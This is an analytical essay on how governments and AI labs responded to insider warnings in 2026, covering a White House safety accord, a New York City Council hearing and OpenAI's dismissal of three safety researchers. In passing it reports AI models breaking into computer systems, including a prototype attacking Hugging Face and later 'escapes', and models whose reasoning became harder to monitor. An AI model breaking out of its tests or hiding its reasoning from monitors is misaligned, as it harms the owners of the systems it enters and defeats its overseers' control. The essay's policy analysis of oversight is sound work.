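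The new policy may still send the police the names of many harmless people, a risk that the ministers did not address in their demands. Novelists, players of violent games and people who are angry but harmless all write about violence. Suppose 1 million accounts discuss violence in a year, and 100 of the users will go on to attack somebody. A company that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would send the police about 10,000 other names. More than 99% of the people it reported would not have gone on to attack anyone. OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations and can do better than that, but any looser test will produce more false reports, and some people who need help may stop asking a chatbot for it.

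The employees who wanted to call the police may have been right about this account even if the rule they favoured would work badly across thousands of accounts. To judge that rule, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had decided not to report and what their users did next.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

Neither Meta nor OpenAI disputed the facts of these two cases for long, but President Trump disputed the danger itself. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he published six posts on Truth Social, calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax wilder than "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report.

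The posts were mainly a response to the heads of AI companies, though Coxon may have helped cause the argument. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Amodei worried a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Trump singled out Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

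Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. His argument has some basis. As ABC News notes, the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, without a new act of Congress. But this kind of safeguard works only if the president believes the warning, and Trump had just said publicly that he did not.

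He called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". An employee considering taking a document to a federal agency could reasonably wonder how the president's officials would treat her. No whistleblower law changed that day, but a law is less useful to an employee who doubts the government will enforce it.

### The White House accord

Fifteen days later, Trump hosted the executives for lunch at the White House. That morning he had promised never to support guardrails or other limits on AI, but the signed agreement he posted that evening said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

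The signatories were Trump, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber and colleagues describe commitments that come to four steps:

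1. The company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. It gives the staff who oversee those controls enough authority to make them work.
3. It brings in an independent external auditor to assess the controls.
4. It sets up a committee of its board to review what the internal and external auditors report.

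The promise about breaking into systems is the most specific part of the accord, and it clearly responds to the summer's incidents. None of the steps, as reported, gives employees a way to reach the auditor or the board committee, or protects them if they try. Under the accord, an auditor might have found the problem with monitoring that worried the two OpenAI employees, but nobody would have had to show the auditor the employees' emails.

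#### Promises without penalties

The voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When asked how the government would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, which polices companies that mislead consumers.

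That omission matters because other laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor may be deceiving consumers, and the FTC has long brought cases over broken privacy promises. Under California's SB 53, which is more direct, a large developer breaks state law if it writes the accord's controls into its published safety framework and then ignores them. The companies can avoid this by keeping the details of those controls out of their frameworks.

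The accord's defenders see it as a reasonable beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. The agreement also took weeks to reach, while Congress had failed to produce a text for its main bill, and it covered every company whose insiders had made headlines that month.

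Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. He pointed to the recent break-ins and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between the companies. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Amodei said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

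Critics could also point to the combined $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. The donation does not prove that OpenAI bought lenient terms. Trump had opposed AI regulation for years, and Anthropic, which had a much worse relationship with him, received the same terms.

#### Deadlines and auditors

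For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

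Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who led the FTC when it sent its orders to the chatbot companies. His presence might connect the accord to an agency with enforcement powers, though the commitments remain voluntary.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors hired early could help write better standards. They could also end up checking a company against its own rules, which would show whether it was keeping its promises but not whether the promises were good.

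Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the government demanded accredited auditors. But the question is a good one, because an auditor under the accord could be formally independent and still see only what the company chose to show, much as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

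Meanwhile, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's existing computer fraud law. Unlike the accord, the case could force OpenAI to hand over its records if the court lets it proceed.

### The New York City Council hearing

New York City's government made more direct use of insiders than the White House did. By 17 September, nine days after Coxon's posts, Clark (2026) had reported an appeal for whistleblowers to come forward, in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*. On 25 September Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, published a package of bills, and she called a hearing of all 51 members for 5 October, the first such hearing since 2022.

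"Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI", Menin said in a statement quoted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). She asked current and former employees to bring information, publicly or in confidence. Her statement gives insiders a little too much credit, since the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the companies involved. But few officials have named whistleblowers so plainly as their reason for acting.

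#### Getting the companies to attend

The Council invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX's AI unit and Meta. Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that none of them was likely to attend. Meta agreed early to send somebody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The SpaceX unit did not answer its invitations, so the Council issued a subpoena. The company replied to the subpoena, but Menin's spokesperson still did not expect it to send a witness.

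On 28 September the New York City Council announced that it had secured the first public testimony under oath from the four companies since the recent incidents. Menin got policy and safety staff rather than the chief executives House Democrats had wanted to question. But she controlled her own agenda and had subpoena power, which the House Democrats lacked.

#### The testimony

The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. Coxon told the Council that the companies had a startup mindset of breaking things and fixing them later, which he said might suit a photo-sharing app. He thought that "on the current path" it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction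 (ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)).

In September he had posted predictions of very dangerous systems, and now, under oath, he put the chance of losing control above 50%. An oath adds little to a forecast, because no prosecutor can prove that a witness lied about the future. It would have mattered more if the Council had asked him what he saw at Anthropic, such as which test results had worried his colleagues and what their managers did about them. Confidentiality agreements would have made those questions hard to answer in public, which is one reason to also offer confidential interviews.

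The companies' representatives said their systems were already improving people's lives and that the companies were focused on safety. Menin asked each representative to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best".

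Menin was a little unfair. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the figure, and a precise answer would have sounded more informed than it was. Dwyer also made a commitment more useful than a percentage when she said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep them under control. A council member could then have asked whether OpenAI had such a case for the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and who had signed it.

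#### The bills

Menin's package would require every AI system sold in the city to have an off switch and to undergo outside validation before sale. It would also let New Yorkers sue a developer if someone removes the safeguards from its system and uses the system to harm them. Other bills before the Council cover chatbots, incident reporting and deceptive deepfakes.

Under one bill, the city would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines it collects from AI companies after the whistleblowers' reports. That would address the financial pressure that keeps many employees quiet, but only if the fines were large. The hypothetical engineer described earlier lost at least $980,000 when her company dismissed her. If the city paid 30% of a fine, the highest rate the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, it would have to collect about $3.3 million before her award covered the loss. She would get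 nothing if the company had broken no rule, because there would be no fine.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, opposed the bounty and the right to sue. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues for the Chamber that both would encourage speculative lawsuits without necessarily making anyone safer. He also objects that the validation bill would work like government approval and would apply to low-risk software as well as frontier models. The objection about scope seems fair, because the bill covers AI systems in general, while the hearing was mostly about a handful of companies.

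The Chamber did support protecting employees "and contractors" who report legitimate public safety concerns in good faith. On this point it went further than California, whose legislators dropped contractors from SB 53, the best-known AI whistleblower law.

The city's validation rule would also have limited reach, applying to what companies sell in New York but not to models they keep for internal use. The Trump administration might try to stop it. Gioino reports that the Justice Department has a task force for suing states over their AI laws, and that Colorado gutted its law five weeks after the department sued. Menin replies that cities should lead when the federal government fails to act. She notes that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons more closely than AI.

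### A specific document or a general warning

Officials responded differently to the leaks about Meta and Tumbler Ridge than to the warnings of September 2026.

| | Meta's chatbot rules | Tumbler Ridge | September 2026 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders disclosed | A written policy | A debate about one account | Mostly judgements about future systems |
| Who was at risk | Children using the chatbots | The victims of an attack that had already happened | Potentially everyone, at an unknown date |
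| First response | Senate inquiry the next day | Ministers' summons within days | Trump's "hoax" posts six days after Coxon resigned |
| What the companies did | Deleted the passages before publication | Changed the referral policy within six days | Promised controls and audits, with the first deadlines three months after signing |

A specific disclosure lets officials ask questions the company can answer. Hawley could ask who approved a particular passage, and Solomon could ask why OpenAI had not called the police. Menin, by contrast, asked for the probability of catastrophe and got "I don't know". If she had asked how many times each company's models had reached the internet without permission in the past year, a witness under oath would have found it hard to call the number irrelevant.

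Officials can also disagree about what a general warning means. Nobody who read Meta's rules could call the problem a hoax, but Trump could dismiss a prediction about superintelligence without contradicting any published test. Even supporters of regulation wanted different things from the Council. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, asked at the same hearing for action on harms that New Yorkers already face (EPIC (2026)).

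But specific evidence may not be the main reason for the faster response. Meta lost almost nothing by deleting a few passages, and OpenAI could change a referral rule without delaying a product, whereas slowing the development of frontier models could cost a company billions of dollars. That difference in cost could determine how quickly a company acts, however good the evidence is. Governments also already had laws and agencies for protecting children and investigating violent crime.

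The emails about OpenAI's monitoring help distinguish between these explanations because they combined specific evidence with the burdensome remedy of delaying pre-release tests. The accord included a promise to stop models from breaking into systems but did not require OpenAI to delay a test or publish the emails.

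## How labs treat the people who speak and what they change

Two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three of its safety researchers over an alleged leak. Dismissal is the harshest response a lab can make to a disclosure, and labs often combine several milder ones. Meta, for example, confirmed that its leaked chatbot rules were genuine and deleted some passages that it called mistakes.

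| Response | Example | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had not disbanded its Preparedness team | Whether the team's work continued as before |
| Correct | Dario Amodei called one Axios claim about his views "absurd" | How accurate the rest of the article was |
| Concede | Sam Altman accepted in 2024 that OpenAI's exit terms were wrong | Whether he had known about them, as he denied |
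| Change a practice | OpenAI loosened its test for referring users to the police | Whether the new test works better |
| Search for the source | OpenAI tried to find out who had described its Astra model to a reporter | Whether it suspected the right people |
| Dismiss | Google dismissed Blake Lemoine in 2022 | Whether he would have kept his job if he had stayed quiet |

A lab's denial needs careful reading because it may not contradict the report it responds to. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was splitting up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to the head of safety. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic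 model risks* (2026) notes that the newspaper had described senior staff in existing teams taking over such areas, so both descriptions could fit the same arrangement.

Labs usually search for the source of a leak in private, and the public learns of the search only if someone loses their job or talks to a reporter. OpenAI has dismissed people over alleged leaks at least twice. In April 2024 it fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, at the same time as Leopold Aschenbrenner, The Decoder reported.

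### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The events of 2026 began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article reportedly described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and started looking for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

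The three people OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been trying to find out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring them. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside evaluators on that case. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

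In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, the other evaluator in the Hugging Face case. California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages unless the employer reasonably believes they are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

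Korbak later described his dismissal on X. He said that OpenAI told him at a meeting with its head of safety that it no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. When the Journal broke the story on 1 October, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at the company, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied wrongdoing and said their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

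OpenAI replied on X the next day, 9 October. It accused the three of a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specific reason, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) points out.

The table compares the two accounts. "Reportedly" marks claims from press reports about OpenAI's investigation, which the company has not set out in its own public statements.

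| Question | OpenAI's side | The researchers' side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they leak the Astra story? | Reportedly suspected a leak, but has not publicly accused them of this one | No, and they don't know who did | Source unknown |
| Did they have outside contacts? | Reportedly yes, with Greenblatt | Yes, as part of their jobs; the letter does not name Greenblatt | Agreed in general |
| Did they share anything confidential? | Yes, reportedly details of model designs | No | Disputed |
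| What was on their phones? | Reportedly, Signal chats with Greenblatt set to delete messages | The letter does not discuss this | Content unknown |
| Was METR a reason? | Has not linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was | Disputed |
| Why did Wang lose her job? | No separate public reason | She says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email | Unknown |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation | Disputed |

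### Weighing the two accounts

The dispute over the rules should be the easiest to settle, because OpenAI could publish the relevant policies, with their dates, without revealing anything about its models. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". Both sides could be partly right, since a general ban on sharing confidential material can be clear even if the rules for an unprecedented investigation are not.

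The researchers chose their words carefully too. They wrote in their letter that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies", which is weaker than saying he never broke one. They also wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share materials, and the question is whether they still contained anything confidential. Balesni could honestly have thought a document was safe to share while a colleague thought a competitor could work out a design from it. Constantin reports a firmer denial, that the three never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

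They also argue that they had no motive to leak the Astra story, because the leak undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. That is plausible, since companies may talk less freely after a leak. But somebody who shared their aims might have hoped that publicity would force the companies to act.

OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The later press reports concern Greenblatt, who worked at a different organisation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company describes a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but does not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case. Each person may have faced a different complaint.

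OpenAI has legitimate reasons for not listing them. Describing what leaked could repeat the leak, and employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public. But the researchers also say they heard rumours about a shared board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. If that is true, the company never gave them a chance to answer an allegation circulating among their colleagues.

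#### What the Signal chats can prove

Signal's disappearing messages feature deletes messages after a set time, and either person in a chat can turn it on. Someone leaking secrets would want to use it, but so would people who value their privacy. Using it therefore looks less suspicious if many innocent colleagues use it too.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular researcher leaked something, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of researchers who don't leak also use them, finding the setting on her phone raises the probability only to 27%. If 10% of non-leakers use them, it rises to 69%. The feature is popular among people who work on AI and security, so the true share is probably closer to 60% than to 10%. OpenAI may have had better evidence, such as messages that had not yet disappeared or records of who opened which files, but it has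 not published any.

Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came within weeks of the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That case has no known connection to the three researchers, but a company that thinks it may have had a spy in the building will probably be less patient with ambiguous behaviour.

#### Wang's access to an executive's email

Wang's explanation mainly concerns her access to an executive's email rather than outside evaluators. The executive had given her the access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, so the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

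OpenAI should have records of her first request to IT, when she opened the message and when she reported it to the executive. If those records support her account, opening one email by mistake seems a weak reason to dismiss her. If they show that she opened several sensitive messages before reporting any, OpenAI's decision would look much more reasonable. The company has not publicly confirmed or denied her account.

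#### Whether the three were whistleblowers

In their letter to Altman, House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own defence that they shared nothing confidential and that talking to outsiders was their job. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) said the researchers claimed they had lost their jobs for voicing safety concerns. Their own letter does not make that claim, although Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company. Wang warned colleagues there that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could lead to their dismissal too.

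The public evidence is not enough to fairly call any of the three a leaker, or to say with confidence that OpenAI punished them for their views. OpenAI should do more of the explaining, because it made the accusation and holds most of the records.

### Why contact with outside evaluators is a hard case

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with evaluators. That question would remain even if all three had broken the rules, because employees sometimes can't usefully help an evaluator without revealing confidential information.

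Suppose an evaluator is reviewing an incident and asks its contact at the lab whether it should look at anything else. The contact knows that a newer model, which the review does not cover, hides more of its reasoning. Mentioning it would reveal an unreleased design, but if he says no, the review may miss the most important fact. He can ask his manager for permission, but the manager might refuse because the answer would reveal a trade secret or because it would embarrass the company, and the evaluator would not know which.

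Korbak's position was partly similar, in that METR and Redwood depended on their contacts to understand the material because OpenAI had limited what they could review. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication was essential to building trust. A contact who only forwards approved files poses less risk to the company but is much less helpful to the reviewers.

Official contact is also hard to separate from ordinary professional conversation. People in this field change employers often and discuss research with former colleagues. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models; Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute; and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Redwood's official role in the Hugging Face review did not entitle everyone there to hear about every OpenAI project. A remark to Greenblatt might have been proper if it was part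 of the review, but a breach of confidence if it was about Astra.

Balesni's work with other companies was harder still. Labs can't agree to avoid a type of design without describing it, and the description might show a competitor how to build it. He says he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives and kept his managers informed. If so, people at the top of OpenAI supported the project, though they may not have approved each document he shared.

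American law forbids the officers of a listed company from misleading its financial auditors, and the auditors have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential. An employee who answers an auditor's question honestly is doing what the law expects. AI evaluators have no comparable legal status, and almost no American law protects employees who take warnings to them.

A lab could provide some of this clarity by contract. It could name the people at each evaluator who have signed confidentiality agreements, list the subjects staff may discuss with them, and keep a record of the conversations. The record would protect both sides by showing what an accused employee had shared. But few people would criticise their executives in a conversation those executives could read, so staff would also need a confidential way to contact evaluators.

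On 12 September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, evaluators will be able to find out more for themselves and depend less on what one contact is willing to tell them. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to back out or limit METR's access. By the end of October there was no public sign that it had done either.

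### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The two companies changed several practices after the summer's break-ins. They have mostly attributed the changes to the incidents or to their own plans.

| Change | What came before it | The company's apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins, July 2026 | OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's announcement |
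| OpenAI published a 37-page incident report, August | The attack, then questions from Congress | The attack |
| Altman promised evaluators closer access, 12 September | The Hugging Face review; Coxon's posts four days earlier | Unclear |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, autumn | Another escape in late September; the Times article about the employees' emails | Probably the escape |
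| OpenAI announced new monitors, late October | The attack; the two employees' warnings months earlier | The attack |
| Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model, disclosed in November | The summer's break-ins; Coxon's resignation | More time for security work |

The pause is the most costly of these changes. Earlier in the year, executives had reportedly overruled the two employees who wanted closer monitoring of tests. By the autumn, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had stopped testing its most capable models, at least for a time, which was much more than the employees had reportedly asked for.

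The escapes are a simpler explanation for the pause than their emails. The pause came at about the same time as the Times article, but OpenAI had just disclosed another escape and had already paused training once that summer. An executive who thought in the spring that the danger was small would have had good reason to change his mind after two escapes.

The emails could more plausibly have influenced the new monitors, because the two employees who wrote them wanted better monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced the result of its replay test on the day of the House Democrats' letter, so the engineering work must have started earlier and the letter can't have prompted it. The two employees may have helped design the monitors, or OpenAI's engineers may have concluded from the attack alone that better monitoring was needed.

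OpenAI's failure to mention the emails is only weak evidence that they had no effect. A company would probably be reluctant to credit its employees' warnings even if they had made a difference. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and saying it had improved its monitoring because staff asked for it would help the plaintiffs show that it knew about the problem beforehand.

Published incident reports can make some leaks unnecessary. When OpenAI itself announces an escape, an employee doesn't have to risk a career to reveal it. But the company decides what its reports include, and the public learned of the two employees' earlier warnings from insiders.

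Anthropic's clearest change was to search its old test runs, which it did because of another company's announcement. The reasons for its later steps are less clear. Amodei called for slower development four days after Coxon resigned and said he largely agreed with Coxon. That is about as close as any chief executive has come to endorsing an insider's warning, but his essay was mainly a proposal for the whole industry. Anthropic has described the delay to its own training as a security decision, and outsiders have only the company's own account of how much work it held back.

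### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They knew the people involved and had presumably heard from some of them, but they were also defending themselves against an accusation of misconduct. They did not specify how many colleagues were afraid or give examples of what those colleagues had stopped doing. Forlini found that the argument over the dismissals continued inside OpenAI, so at least some staff were still willing to discuss it.

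The complaint is older than these dismissals. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish. The three researchers said the culture was open until the previous week. If Kokotajlo was right, they may have slightly overstated its openness, or the culture may have recovered after the period he described.

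A chilling effect could make people write less down, use disappearing messages or avoid evaluators. There is little public evidence that people are writing less down or avoiding evaluators. The Signal chats date from before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have caused them. The chats might reflect an older fear, since everyone at OpenAI knew what had happened to Aschenbrenner, but plenty of people who aren't afraid of their employer use disappearing messages. Because of the investigation, an employee who has heard about the phone checks might now leave Signal's deletion setting off because it looks suspicious, or might stop messaging evaluators altogether.

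Still, insiders kept talking to reporters. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for its article of 24 November, almost eight weeks after the dismissals became public. Former employees of OpenAI and other labs testified in New York on 5 October, four days after the first report. But some of the Axios sources did not work at either company, and the New York witnesses had already left their jobs, so OpenAI could no longer dismiss them.

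More leaks could even be a sign that employees feel less safe using other routes. Suppose that in an ordinary month 20 worried employees tell a manager, 10 talk to an evaluator and 2 talk to a reporter, and that after a dismissal those numbers change to 10, 2 and 6. Leaks would triple even though the number of employees speaking up fell from 32 to 18. The company would also be worse off, because it would hear about fewer problems before they reached the news.

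A better test would compare what current staff say under their own names. Of the 1,224 people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. As thezvi noted, OpenAI endorsed that letter, so signing it carried little risk. A letter asking the company to explain the dismissals would be a harder test. If only 20 of the 394 signed it, fear could be one reason, though some of the rest might believe OpenAI's account.

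### How Anthropic treated staff who agreed with Coxon

Anthropic seems at first to have been much more tolerant. Evan Hubinger and at least one other current employee publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, and Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic is not known to have punished either of them, and Amodei also agreed with Coxon.

Hubinger's post tested that tolerance, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and he was writing about his own department's work. A more cautious company might have asked him to delete it. Junior staff who saw a senior colleague criticise the state of the research and keep his job had some reason to think they could do the same.

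But Hubinger expressed a general judgement close to his chief executive's, and he revealed no model design. OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of mishandling information. OpenAI has also tolerated some alarming opinions. KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, described a February 2026 post on X in which an OpenAI engineer wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." There is no known report that the company punished the engineer. The same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety executive who had opposed a planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. She and the company dispute the reason, but she had objected to a specific product, which challenges management more directly than a general fear about AI does.

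The fair comparison would be with an Anthropic employee who publicly opposed a particular launch, or whom the company suspected of giving an evaluator details of an unreleased model, but no such case is publicly known. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024, and former staff, including Coxon and Benton, have criticised it freely since leaving. Current staff can evidently say that AI might kill everyone, but nobody outside the company knows how it would treat an employee who said the next version of Claude should not be released.

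## Whether press coverage causes government action

Governments, like the labs, rarely explain why they changed course. Greg Casar's October letter to OpenAI is an exception, because it cites the ignored warnings and the dismissals that prompted it. When a president signs an accord three weeks after a resignation, he may be reacting to the resignation, an earlier accident, lobbying, chief executives' public statements, or a mixture of these. A bill that appears after a news story may have been in draft for a year. Official interest can also cause coverage, since reporters write about what powerful people are discussing.

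### September 2026 and its rival causes

Jacob Coxon's resignation is a good example because so much else happened in the same few weeks.

| Possible cause | Date | What it could explain | What it can't easily explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Announced 21 and 30 July | The accord's promise to stop models breaking into systems | Why so many members of Congress spoke up on 9 September in particular |
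| Coxon's posts and his colleagues' support | From 8 September | The rush of statements over the next three days | What the bills contained, since most were older |
| Dario Amodei's call to slow development | 12 September | Trump's "hoax" posts two days later | Anything members said before 12 September |
| Lobbying by the companies | All year | The accord's mild terms | Why the accord came that month |
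| Bills already in draft | 2025 to July 2026 | What members proposed | Why they pressed for votes that week |
| The midterms and anger over data centres | All autumn | Trump's wish to calm voters | The accord's detailed steps on controlling models |

Coxon's posts very probably caused the rush of statements from members of Congress that followed. Coxon posted on a Tuesday evening and Amodei published his essay that Saturday, so statements made from Wednesday to Friday could not have been responses to the essay. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action in those days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Members could have said all this about the break-ins in August, although they were in recess for most of that month.

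They had less effect on the people who control the agenda. The only AI bill Speaker Johnson planned to bring to the floor the following week was about data centres. A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility.

The causes are much harder to separate after 12 September. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention rising after Coxon's posts and rising further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. If Coxon prompted Amodei to write, Coxon was partly responsible for Amodei's influence on Washington, but if Amodei would have written anyway, that influence was a competing cause.

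The evidence favours the second view, though not decisively. Coxon may have influenced which week Amodei published, but did not give him the idea. In an essay that June, Amodei had already urged governments to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" to deal with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Sam Altman had moved in the same direction after the Hugging Face attack. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

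Amodei's essay did influence at least one other company. Altman promised closer access for outside evaluators, matching a commitment Anthropic had just made, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day. The most likely immediate cause of his promise is a competitor's announcement.

The companies also had their own interests. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, which would have replaced many state laws with one federal standard. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders shortly before they sold shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction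 distracted from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true, but it is also consistent with the lobbying explanation.

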